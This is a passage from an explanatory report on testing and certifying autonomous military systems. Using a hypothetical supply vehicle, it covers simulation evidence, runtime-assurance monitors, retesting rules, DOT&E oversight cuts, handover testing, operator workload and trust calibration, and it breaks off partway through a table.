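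A validated simulator can reduce the number of live trials. In a *Bayesian* analysis, the team decides how much weight to give earlier evidence, then combines that evidence with new results. If it treats its simulations as equivalent to 30 live successes, it needs only 29 more to match the usual 59. But the figure of 30 is a judgement, and a team under pressure to finish may set it too high.

Some tests combine real and simulated parts. The real supply vehicle could drive along an empty track while a computer feeds simulated images of a worker stepping into the road to the vehicle's software. This *live, virtual and constructive* testing uses the real brakes and steering without endangering anybody, but it does not test whether the camera would have detected the worker.

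The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing is known as DOT&E, after its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live operational tests of every combat situation are not feasible, and calls for testers to validate simulations rigorously and continuously. One obstacle is that programmes often build their own simulation tools. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon supply common, validated tools to testers and contractors. Programmes would then share the cost of validation, but any error left in a tool would affect every programme that used it.

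CNAS also recommends changing the safety rules for live tests, because a crash of an uncrewed vehicle poses a different risk to human life than a crash of a crewed one. For the supply vehicle, a test range could then allow a high-speed run at a foam dummy, which it would not permit with a driver in the cab.

### From simulation to orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the staged testing of a neural network that decided where a small satellite should point. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

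| Stage | Runs | Real equipment | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with textbook physics | Thousands | None | Performance across many combinations and deliberately difficult cases |
| Simulation with a model of this satellite | Number not given | None | More confidence in the network's performance |
| Processor in the loop | 10 | The spacecraft's processor | Commands came too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and a calculation of the pointing commands contained an error |
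| Hardware in the loop | 8 | The processor and a twin of the satellite's attitude control board | Behaviour close to that later seen in orbit, with no specific fault named |
| Flight | One test plotted | The whole satellite | The network turned the sensor away as the Sun approached and kept the required separation |

In the two "in the loop" stages, the real equipment exchanged data with a running simulation, so each of the network's decisions affected its next input. Testing a processor with recorded data can show that the software runs fast enough, but it cannot reveal that frequent commands will keep a satellite from settling. The team skipped a further stage, in which robots imitate the satellite's movement, mainly because the network did no sensing or perception.

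Connecting the real processor revealed both named faults in ten runs, after thousands of simulations had not. More runs of the same simulation might not have found them. The small number of processor runs still limits what the team can infer about reliability, since even eight flawless runs would rule out only failure rates above about 31%.

The simulated pointing usually stayed within 5 degrees of the flight data, with the largest differences while the satellite settled after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues made these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position. The comparisons therefore show that the models reproduced this flight well, which is easier than predicting a flight in advance.

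The team also tried a *watchdog*, a statistical model that examines activity inside the network and predicts whether the network will meet its requirements. The watchdog's prediction started to fall about 900 s into the flight. By about 1,250 s, the satellite had turned so far from the Sun that it no longer met the 30-degree pointing requirement, so an operator would have had almost six minutes' warning. The result is promising, but one flight does not establish how often the watchdog would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

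### What the results permit

Under task-based certification, an army might certify the supply vehicle to drive on clear roads by day after 299 successful trips and to stop at roadworks after 299 successful stops, but withhold certification for driving in fog. The Department of Defense expects this approach to get useful capabilities into service earlier, but acknowledges that realistic scenarios are expensive to develop and that experts may disagree about complex decisions.

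The tasks can also affect one another. A vehicle may drive well on clear roads and stop well at roadworks, yet fail when roadworks appear just as it is avoiding a cyclist. The army therefore needs to test whole journeys before it certifies the tasks in combination.

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects the test evidence to a claim. For the supply vehicle, part of it might look like this:

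- **Claim:** The vehicle is safe enough to carry supplies between the two depots by day.
  - **Supporting claim:** It stops at least 5 m short of people in its path. The evidence is 299 live successes, 100,000 simulated approaches and measurements of the brakes.
  - **Supporting claim:** It reaches a safe stop if nobody answers its call. The evidence is 59 runs with an empty operator's chair.
  - **Challenge:** All 299 live runs used the same dummy. The team answers with 60 further runs using dummies of different sizes and postures.

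The challenge is called a *defeater* because it could defeat the argument if left unanswered. Writing defeaters down helps a reviewer see which assumption supports which conclusion, and can reveal that apparently separate evidence shares a weakness. For example, if the stopping distances and the choice of live tests both came from one faulty simulator, neither would do much to confirm the other.

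The guidebook warns that assurance cases can become intricate and that confidence in the whole argument is hard to calculate. They can also become paperwork for a conclusion that everybody already believes. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the case missed serious dangers.

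### Runtime assurance

An onboard monitor can reduce how much an army has to prove about the driving software. The monitor provides *runtime assurance*, which means it checks the system's actions during operation and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. For example, the supply vehicle could have a simple monitor with its own distance sensor. When the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, the monitor applies the brakes fully if anything in the vehicle's path is 17 m away and the vehicle has not started braking. The vehicle travels 2 m in the 0.2 s before the brakes act and 10 m while braking, which leaves the required 5 m gap.

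Hobbs and colleagues distinguish several monitor designs. A *switching* monitor hands control to a backup, which may stop the vehicle or continue the job in a simpler way. A *filtering* monitor changes the command as little as possible, for example by reducing the speed from 10 to 8 m/s. Some monitors check a fixed limit, while others predict the vehicle's path and intervene if it will cross a limit. Filtering interrupts the mission less, but the monitor needs access to low-level controls that another supplier may have designed.

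According to the Department of Defense, a programme with a validated monitor can accept weaker evidence about the autonomous software, because the monitor intervenes when the system leaves its permitted limits. This can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. For example, if the driving software fails in at most 1% of encounters, and the monitor misses at most 1% of those failures, the combined failure rate is at most 0.01%. Demonstrating that rate directly with 95% confidence would take almost 30,000 successful runs. Demonstrating the two 1% rates separately takes 299 successful runs each, or 598 in total, but confidence in the combined result falls to about 90%.

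However, the monitor now needs the same proof as the software it replaces. The driving software must have failed in each of the monitor's 299 runs, so the team has to cause failures, for example by deleting a person from the software's list of obstacles. If these artificial failures differ from real ones, the 1% figure may be wrong. If the monitor and the driving software share a sensor, mud on it could also blind both.

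The monitor's limits can also be wrong. The A320 software that blocked the thrust reversers was a protective check too, and it prevented the pilots from slowing the aircraft. A monitor that brakes fully for every plastic bag would satisfy the stopping requirement but cause late deliveries and perhaps rear-end collisions. According to the guidebook, runtime assurance adds its own verification work, and defining a safety boundary with many dimensions is difficult.

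The monitor is still useful despite this objection, because a program that compares one distance with one limit is much easier to analyse than a neural network that drives, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that it follows its rule. They still have to test whether its sensor detects people and whether full braking is the right response. An army can therefore accept less evidence about how well the vehicle drives only after it has strong evidence on those two points. The satellite study does not establish how well this works in practice, because Hobbs and colleagues left their results for the monitor to a later paper.

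### When to test again

A certificate applies to a particular version of the system, doing a particular job in particular conditions. A change to any of these can invalidate some of the evidence:

| Change to the supply vehicle | What the team should repeat |
|---|---|
| A new fuel display with no connection to the driving software | Tests of the display, and a check that the separation works |
| A new vision model | Stopping and calling tests, including some the developers have never seen |
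| Permission to resume driving without waiting for the operator | Tests of every change of control, and perhaps of the whole system |
| A move from roads with painted lines to unmarked roads | Tests in the new conditions |
| Software that learns in service | Old and new scenarios, on a regular schedule |

Developers can reduce the testing needed for small updates by isolating safety-critical code from the rest. The Department of Defense recommends thorough tests for changes to the critical part and lighter tests for changes elsewhere. This works only if no safety-critical code is left outside the critical part. For example, the software that outlines cones on the operator's screen is safety-critical because an operator steering past a road crew depends on it, even though it may look like part of the display.

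Changes in the mission can be easier to overlook because the vehicle stays the same. The guidebook gives the example of an army sending a ground vehicle built for American roads to Britain, where traffic drives on the left. Another example is a surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS and has to work in a war where the enemy jams the signal. The old test results still hold for the original mission, but they are a poor guide to how the vehicle will perform in the new one.

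Software that learns in service can change without an update or a new mission. In another of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, so it may then refuse to use an ordinary dirt road. Learning software can also lose the ability to handle rare events, because most of its new experience comes from common ones. Repeating a fixed set of old scenarios can detect this, but the team also needs new scenarios, since the software may have learned to do well on those it has seen before.

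Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to move gradually toward networks that learn in orbit. Developers currently train a network on the ground and leave it unchanged in flight. Next, they may retrain it on the ground and send periodic updates, which still allows time for tests. Training on board would leave much less time, so safety would depend heavily on watchdogs and monitors. The paper does not offer a method for verifying a network that keeps learning in orbit.

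### The Pentagon's rules for retesting

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 also sets rules for retesting weapons, and the Department of Defense reprints these rules in its guidebook. After a weapon completes its initial operational test, testers must ensure that any further changes have not degraded critical safety features. They must use automated tools whenever feasible and identify any new *operating state*, roughly a mode in which the system behaves differently.

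DOT&E can then order tests of each new or revised state. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, DOT&E may require another operational test of the whole system. For the supply vehicle, a new mode for following a truck in convoy would be a new state. Letting the vehicle take back control from the operator on its own would change how it moves between two existing states. The directive also requires monitoring of the design and the environment to identify when more tests are necessary.

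Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires the programme manager to set criteria that will trigger new tests after delivery. The test plan must explain how the programme will monitor for relevant changes. Testers must automate repeat tests as far as possible, record versions of models and data, and be able to detect when incoming data start to differ from earlier data. They must also support returning the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

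The manual requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never receive. The dataset must include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs and grow over time.

The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The network that flew the XQ-58A aircraft and the one that pointed the satellite both used reinforcement learning, so the manual's procedures would not apply to either.

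### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The directive leaves important decisions about retesting to DOT&E, which has lost much of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end contractor support. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 positions were filled at the time. Hegseth argued that the office did redundant, non-essential work beyond what the law required, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

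The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Civilian positions had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Positions for land and expeditionary warfare, the area closest to a supply vehicle, fell from 19 to 4 and had recovered only to 5. Military Times reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that the office also abolished a directorate whose responsibilities included emerging technologies.

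The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The cuts may not explain the whole decline, since Military Times lists other reasons for removing programmes, including completed tests, cancellations, mergers and DOT&E decisions that oversight was no longer necessary. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons.

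Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO's report is evidence of reduced oversight, but GAO did not confirm any case in which an undetected problem had reached troops.

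Hegseth defended the wider reform of weapons buying in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Soldiers do face risks while they wait years for a better vehicle, but less independent testing makes it harder to know whether the new vehicle reduces them. The shortage of staff could matter again after every update to an autonomous system, because someone has to recognise when a software change has created a new operating state and order the tests. Test procedures may also change, because DOT&E plans to overhaul the Pentagon's test policies, guidance and manuals.

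## Testing who is in control and how control changes hands

Suppose a software update lets the supply vehicle take back control from the operator on its own. The cameras and brakes work as before, so repeating the stopping tests would not reveal the change. The update affects whether the operator or the vehicle is driving at a given moment, and testers can check that only if someone has written down which one should be driving.

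### Allocating control task by task

The Department of Defense wants clear, testable requirements for authority, responsibility and handover procedures. A test team can start by recording, for each task, who acts, who may override, who answers for the result, and what each side needs to know about the other. For the supply vehicle, part of the record might look like this:

| Task | Who acts | Who may override | Who answers for the result | What the operator must see | What the vehicle must receive |
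|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a person on a clear road | Vehicle | Operator may brake harder but may not cancel the stop | Manufacturer | The vehicle's speed and an outline around the person | Any brake command |
| Call at roadworks | Vehicle | Operator may take over before the call | Manufacturer | Which vehicle is calling, and why | Confirmation that the operator has seen the call |
| Steer past the road crew | Operator | Vehicle brakes if commands stop for 0.5 s | Operator | Live video, and how old the picture is | A steady stream of commands |
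| Resume self-driving | Vehicle, after the operator offers control | Either may refuse | Operator until the vehicle accepts, then manufacturer | Which of the two is in control | The offer, and a clear view of the lane |

Each row suggests tests. For the first row, the operator could press the accelerator while the vehicle is braking for a dummy. The vehicle passes if it keeps braking.

The law may settle who is responsible for the result, but it varies by jurisdiction. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, describes a 2024 British law, not yet fully in force, that makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how a vehicle behaves while it drives itself. Texas treats the driving system as the vehicle's operator but generally sends traffic citations to the owner or the authorised company. According to DGITM (2024), French rules distinguish operators, who intervene remotely,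 from supervisors, who check that operators follow the procedures. Under any of these rules, investigators will need to know who was in control when a collision occurred, so testers should check the vehicle's log of control changes against an independent recording.

### Interdependence analysis

The allocation table can fail to show the help that one side gives the other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) describes a method for finding it. Analysts split a task into the capacities it requires, then consider different ways to divide the work. They rate whether the performer can do all of the work, can do all of it but not fully reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. They also rate whether another team member's help is essential, would improve reliability, would improve efficiency, or is impossible.

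A few rows for the supply vehicle might read:

| Capacity | Vehicle performs, operator helps | Operator performs, vehicle helps |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the cones | Vehicle can do it but may miss a fallen cone; operator could improve reliability | Operator can do it but has four screens to watch; vehicle could improve reliability |
| Understand the flagman's signals | Vehicle cannot do it | Operator can do it only with the vehicle's help, because the pictures come from its cameras |
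| Brake for a worker who steps out | Vehicle can do it; operator is too far behind events to help | Operator can do it but reacts late because of the video delay; vehicle could improve reliability |

The vehicle cannot understand the flagman, so it has to hand control to the operator, who cannot manage without the cameras. Testers should cover a lens while the operator is steering and see whether the operator notices and stops. Where help is not essential but is meant to improve reliability, they can compare runs with and without it. For example, they can check whether operators miss fewer fallen cones with the software's outlines than without them.

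The ratings are the analysts' judgements, so testers still have to check a rating such as "can do it". Interviews can better inform those judgements. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) recommends interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role.

Both groups want designers to make sure the operator can tell what the vehicle is doing (*observability*), tell what it will do next (*predictability*), and redirect or stop it (*directability*). A tester can check each of these. For predictability, the tester might pause a simulation as the vehicle approaches a parked truck and ask operators whether it will overtake or wait. Operators who are right only half the time are doing no better than guessing.

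### What to test in each loop position

According to the Department of Defense, the focus of the tests should change with the operator's position.

When the operator is in the loop, the main concern is whether the interface helps them make an informed decision. Suppose a new version of the supply vehicle proposes a path past the roadworks and waits for approval. Testers could show an operator 40 proposed paths, eight of which pass too close to the crew. An operator who approved everything would be right 80% of the time but let through every dangerous path. The team should therefore set separate pass criteria for rejecting bad proposals and accepting good ones.

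When the operator is on the loop, testers check whether the system detects problems and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. Suppose the vehicle raises an alert for 95% of problems and operators deal with 90% of alerts in time. Each figure may meet its own requirement, but operators would deal with only about 86% of all problems in time after an alert.

When the operator is out of the loop, the system has to reliably follow the intent of the human's commands. For example, the army could order the vehicle to deliver by noon without using the east bridge. Testers would then cut the radio link and block the other route. The vehicle should stop or arrive late, even though crossing the bridge would get it there on time.

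The department expects that testing the first two positions will often require simulators or controlled settings, while testing systems without human oversight may require more realistic and changeable settings. The supply vehicle needs both kinds of testing because its operator's position changes during a journey.

### No controller, two controllers or a misunderstanding

Test teams can easily miss failures that happen between positions, because a cooperative operator and a good radio link will never produce them.

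Handover tests should include an operator who does not respond. In the simplest version, the operator's chair is empty. In a harder one, the operator presses a button to silence the alarm and then turns to another vehicle. If the software treats the button press as acceptance of control, nobody is driving. A suitable requirement is that the vehicle shall keep control until it receives a steering command, and shall stop safely if none arrives.

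The operator and the vehicle may both act at once. For example, the operator may swerve around a worker just as the vehicle brakes for the same worker. Testers can send conflicting commands at the same time, then 0.2 s and 0.5 s apart, because radio delay can change the order in which they arrive. The test could pass if the log shows exactly one controller of the steering at every moment and a brake command from either side always takes effect.

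*The operator and the vehicle each treat the other as in control.* Suppose the operator offers control back to the vehicle, the vehicle refuses because it cannot detect the lane markings, and the refusal message is lost. The operator now believes that the vehicle is driving, while the vehicle waits for commands. Testers can lose, delay or duplicate the offer, the answer and the confirmation, one message at a time, which gives nine cases, or 18 for handovers in both directions. In each case, they compare the log with the operator's answer to the question "Who is steering?"

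Ambiguous handover procedures, like those that analysts found before the XQ-58A flight test, make this kind of confusion more likely.

### Dividing a handover into timed parts

A total handover time does not show where a delay arose. The supply vehicle's call at roadworks can be split into six parts, each with its own requirement. Limits not given earlier are invented.

| Part | Requirement | Pass criterion |
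|---|---|---|
| Detection | The vehicle shall detect roadworks at least 50 m before the first cone | The log and a surveyed road position show at least 50 m |
| Alert | It shall call within 2 s of detection | The log shows a gap of at most 2 s |
| Link delay | The call shall reach the operator's screen within 0.5 s | Synchronised clocks show at most 0.5 s |
| Regaining awareness | The operator shall understand the scene within 8 s of the call appearing | When testers freeze the simulation at 8 s, the operator correctly places the crew, the cones and the vehicle |
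| Decision | The operator shall choose to steer, wait or call for help within a further 3 s | The first deliberate command comes at most 11 s after the call appears |
| Action | The vehicle shall start to obey within 0.5 s of the command | The two logs show at most 0.5 s |

The five time limits add up to 14 s. At 10 m/s the vehicle would travel 140 m in that time, but it may not detect the roadworks until they are 50 m away, so the operator cannot be responsible for stopping it. If the vehicle stops by itself, a slow handover delays the supplies but does not endanger the crew.

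The requirements for awareness and decision apply to people, so the army has to meet them through screen design, training and staffing. No operator will be fast enough every time, so the criterion should state what proportion of handovers must succeed. If each of the five time limits holds in 95% of handovers and the delays are independent, all five hold in only 77%, so testers should set a limit for the whole handover as well as for its parts.

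Handing control back to the vehicle also needs testing. In one test, the operator could offer control when a second row of cones stands just beyond the first. The vehicle passes if it refuses, shows the reason on the operator's screen, and leaves the operator in control until both the operator and the vehicle have confirmed a change.

### Measuring what the operator knows

*Situation awareness* is a person's understanding of what is happening around a task. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided it into perceiving what is relevant, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The Department of Defense recommends measuring all three.

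Endsley's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* does this by interrupting a simulation. For the supply vehicles, it might work as follows:

1. The operator supervises four simulated vehicles.
2. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the testers freeze the simulation and blank the screens.
3. They ask questions at each level, such as "Where is the worker nearest to vehicle 2?", "Why has vehicle 3 stopped?" and "Which vehicle will need you next?"
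4. They compare the answers with the simulator's record, then resume.

The questions should cover vehicles the operator is not steering, since those are the easiest to lose track of. The scoring should account for guessing, because an operator who picks at random among four vehicles will be right a quarter of the time.

Endsley found in 1995 that a few short freezes did not noticeably affect the performance of fighter pilots in a simulator, which eases the concern that interruptions change the behaviour under test. But the method depends on memory, so it can underrate an operator who does not remember a vehicle's speed but knows where to find it. Testers can instead leave the screens on and time the answers, but this can overrate the operator, because a question about vehicle 4 is a reminder to look at it.

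Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier but cannot replace either method, because an operator who has not noticed a worker does not know they missed anything and may still give a high rating.

The department also recommends testing under stress, heavy workload and fatigue. An operator who answers well after ten minutes may do much worse at the end of a night shift. The department cautions that such methods assume people respond fairly predictably, which they may not do under stress.

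### Evidence from drivers

The largest body of evidence on handovers comes from drivers of partly automated cars. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. When the system needs the driver back, it issues a *transition demand* and continues driving. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least 10 s after the demand before beginning a manoeuvre to stop the car, except in cases such as a severe failure. At the regulation's current maximum of 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 m in that time.

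The 10 s figure therefore specifies how long the car must keep driving, and it is not evidence that drivers are ready to take over after 10 s. A test of the rule needs one run in which the driver responds late and one with no response.

Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of take-over times in a 2019 meta-analysis. The mean was about 2.7 s, but the means for individual conditions ranged from less than 1 s to almost 20 s. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes. They responded faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when they received a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. The last finding supports the Scottish Law Commission's requirement that transition demands give a clear signal to more than one sense. The commission also requires enough time for the person to gain situational awareness.

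Response times varied widely in the conditions where the average was long. A test based on the mean would miss the slowest drivers in the conditions where slow responses are most common. The team should set its limit for a high percentile, such as the time within which 95% of operators respond.

A driver can also take over quickly but badly. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings given 5 s and 7 s before a hazard. With the shorter warning, drivers reacted sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 s to stabilise their steering after resuming control. A test that only times how long drivers take to touch the wheel would not measure their mirror checks, braking or steering stability.

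The criteria for a takeover test should cover takeover time, the smallest gap to any person, the hardest braking, the checks the operator made before moving, and the steadiness of the steering for at least the next 40 s. Suppose one operator of the supply vehicle takes over in 2 s and passes 0.3 m from a worker, while another takes 6 s and leaves 1.5 m. If takeover time were the only criterion, the first operator would score better despite passing much closer to the worker.

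The remote operator will probably be slower than the drivers in these studies. A driver feels the car move and has only one vehicle to think about, while the operator sees the road through delayed video and may be guiding another vehicle when the call arrives. The 2.7 s average is a good reason not to assume instant responses, but it would be far too optimistic as a basis for staffing.

### The UN rules of 2026

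On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, countries voted on identical rules under two treaties. Under one of them, the 1958 agreement, a car produced in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement and voted under the 1998 treaty.

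The 1958 version, numbered 185, is still a draft in December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. The 1998 version has no direct legal force until countries add it to their own rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start that process but may adopt only part of the text or report that it cannot adopt it.

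The rules cover vehicles that need no human backup as well as those with a *fallback user*, the person who takes over when the system signals them to. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the fallback user must be in the vehicle, correctly seated, able to drive, and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. A tester can test each condition separately, for example with a user who is awake and correctly seated but is holding a coffee cup with both hands. The system should then keep driving or bring the car to a safe stop.

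User attention is harder to define. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April proposal to list the zones where a user's gaze counts, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Depending on the situation, looking at one zone might be enough, or the user might need to check several. A gaze tracker can confirm that a user looked at the left mirror but not that they noticed a motorcycle in it, so pausing a simulation to question the user would still be useful.

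The rules also do not settle how much testing is enough. Another April proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), addresses what counts as "sufficient" testing of the response to a take-over request. It encourages manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios, and deletes references to numbers of users and statistical methods for setting sample sizes. This flexibility suits vehicles with very different uses. But ten successful handovers rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and the guidance would give an approval authority little basis for demanding more tests.

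If a civilian company ran the supply vehicles, its remote operator could not be the fallback user, because a fallback user has to be on board. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes remote intervention as support for a system that continues to perform the entire driving task. Telling the vehicle to pass the cones on the left fits that description, but steering it remotely does not. The company would have to show that the vehicle can reach a safe stop with nobody on board, and would need permission under national law to steer it remotely. Germany, for example, has a temporary framework for remote driving that runs until November 2030 and treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver.

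### How many vehicles one operator can handle

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed it as a measure of human-robot interaction in 2003. A common formula is:

fan-out = (time a robot can work unattended / time it needs from the operator) + 1

Suppose each supply vehicle can run for nine minutes unattended and then needs three minutes of an operator's attention. The operator spends one minute steering past the roadworks and the other two understanding the scene, waiting for the flagman and checking the return to self-driving. The fan-out is 9/3 + 1 = 4, which matches the army's plan of four vehicles per operator.

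But four vehicles needing three minutes each take up all 12 minutes of the cycle. The plan works only if each vehicle calls just as the operator finishes with the previous one, and it leaves no time for a drink of water. Real calls arrive irregularly. If both times vary randomly around their averages (following exponential distributions), a standard queueing calculation gives these results:

| Vehicles | Share of time the operator is busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait, including calls answered at once |
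|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 25% | 45 s |
| 3 | 65% | 47% | 1.8 min |
| 4 | 79% | 65% | 3.1 min |

With four vehicles, almost two-thirds of calls arrive while the operator is helping another vehicle. The operator still has quiet periods, because waiting vehicles do not make new calls. An army that looked only at how busy the operator was might conclude that the operator had spare capacity.

Even this calculation assumes that the vehicles call independently. Fog or a failed radio mast could make all four call at once, and the last would then wait nine minutes. Testers should stage two, three and four simultaneous calls. They can check that every waiting vehicle stays safely stopped, that the operator deals with the most urgent case first, and that nobody sends a command to the wrong vehicle.

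The team also has to measure the nine-minute and three-minute figures in realistic conditions. An operator who returns to a vehicle after helping three others may need longer to work out what is happening. If the average attention time rises from three minutes to 4.5, the fan-out falls to three.

### When the operator has no time to control anything

A system can have an assigned operator with a working override who controls nothing in practice. The Department of Defense raises this problem for missile defence, where the operator may have too little time to respond effectively, may trust the system blindly, or may refuse to trust it. The US Army's Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the best-known examples of this problem.

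Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through automation. Firlej and Taeihagh accordingly distinguish *direct* control, such as the power to override a decision, from *indirect* control, which rests on confidence in how the system will perform.

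The same objection applies to the supply vehicle when it fails to recognise a person 50 m ahead. The vehicle takes 10 m to brake and must stop 5 m short of the person, so the brakes must act when the person is 15 m away. The vehicle covers the 35 m before that point in 3.5 s. The radio link delays the video and the command by 0.5 s each, which leaves the operator 2.5 s to notice, decide and press the brake. The average driver in Zhang's meta-analysis took slightly longer than that, usually with a warning, whereas this operator gets no warning and has three other screens to watch.

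To answer the objection, a test would have to show that the operator changes the outcome. The team could make the vehicle ignore a simulated person and count how often the operator stops it in time. If the army claims that operators catch at least 90% of such failures, 29 successes in 29 independent trials would support the claim with 95% confidence. The test should also include runs in which the vehicle behaves correctly, because an operator who brakes every time would otherwise pass without exercising any judgement.

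The operator must not know when a failure is coming, because someone who expects one every few minutes will watch far more closely than someone on an ordinary shift. If the team hides one failure in every two hours of routine supervision, 29 trials take 58 hours. The trials should involve several operators, since 29 successes by one unusually alert person are weak evidence of how the others would perform.

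The operators may well fail this test, and the army could then no longer count them as a safeguard against missed pedestrians. It could slow the vehicle to 5 m/s, where braking takes only 2.5 m, so the operator has 7.5 s instead of 2.5 s. It could also rely on indirect control, by restricting the vehicle to roads without pedestrians or adding an independent braking monitor, and test those measures instead. Response times cannot settle the moral and legal dispute over whether such limits give humans enough control over a weapon, but a test can show when the claim of direct control is false.

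## Stating trust as a requirement and measuring it

An operator may fail to stop the supply vehicle because they have too little time, or because they expect it to stop by itself and look at another screen. Slowing the vehicle helps with the first problem. The second depends on trust, and an army might try to address it by adding "operators shall trust the vehicle" to its requirements.

### Calibrated trust

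*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust from engineering, psychology and sociology, and its definition of trust is still the most common in studies of AI. It describes failures caused by too much trust and by too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

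Besides calibration, the match between trust and what the machine can do, Lee and See use two terms to describe a person's trust:

- *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes.
- *Specificity* is whether trust follows the capability of one function, or of one moment, instead of the whole system's long-run average.

Suppose the supply vehicle detects 99% of barriers by day and 91% at night, and drives equally often in both. An operator who always expects 95% is right on average but trusts the vehicle too much at night and too little by day. A test that compares average trust with average performance would not detect either error.

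A fault in one function may or may not lower trust in others. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar, independent controllers. But *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes a bias called contagion, in which one function's failure lowers trust in unrelated functions. Testers should therefore measure trust in the vehicle's braking separately from trust in its navigation.

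Trust influences whether operators rely on a vehicle but does not determine it. Operators may steer manually despite trusting the vehicle because they are more confident in their own driving, or leave a vehicle they distrust in control because three others need their attention.

### Why "operators shall trust the system" is a bad requirement

A supplier could meet this requirement by misleading the operators. Lee and See cite studies in which people trusted and relied on a system that pointed out targets more when its images were more realistic, and pilots were more likely to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. For the supply vehicle, the supplier could therefore raise trust by drawing sharper outlines around the cones, even if the software still missed as many cones as before.

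Explanations can have the same effect. According to Razin and Alexander, who work at the Institute for Defense Analyses and DOT&E, the appearance of transparency can increase trust whether or not the system reveals anything. They add that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

The MITRE teaming guide by McDermott and colleagues sets calibrated-trust requirements for the machine and its displays. For example, the system must show its operator when it is reliable, when it needs closer oversight and when its performance is unacceptable. The guide's example is a targeting system that notifies its user that it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water.

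These requirements are an improvement because engineers can act on them and a supplier cannot meet them by hiding weaknesses. But they are general templates and set no numerical limits, so the test team has to adapt them:

| Requirement in the guide | A version that the supply vehicle can fail |
|---|---|
| Convey reliability in different contexts | Within 2 s of entering low sun, the vehicle shall show "watch closely". When testers pause the simulation, operators shall name the right status for at least 95% of vehicles. |
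| Minimise false alarms | The vehicle shall make at most one needless call per 100 km. |
| Show when information was last updated | The screen shall show the age of the video picture. Operators shall notice at least 95% of pictures that freeze for more than 1 s. |

An operator could read every display correctly and still approve a dangerous path, so the army also needs requirements for operators' decisions. For the version of the vehicle that proposes paths past roadworks and waits for approval, the army could require that operators responsible for four vehicles accept at most 10% of wrong proposals and reject at most 5% of right ones.

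The wrong proposals in the test also have to resemble the mistakes the vehicle makes in use. Almost any operator would reject a path through the road crew, so a test full of such paths would make over-reliance look rare.

### Counting acceptance and rejection

Suppose an operator considers 200 proposed paths, of which 160 are right:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
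| Vehicle is right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Vehicle is wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

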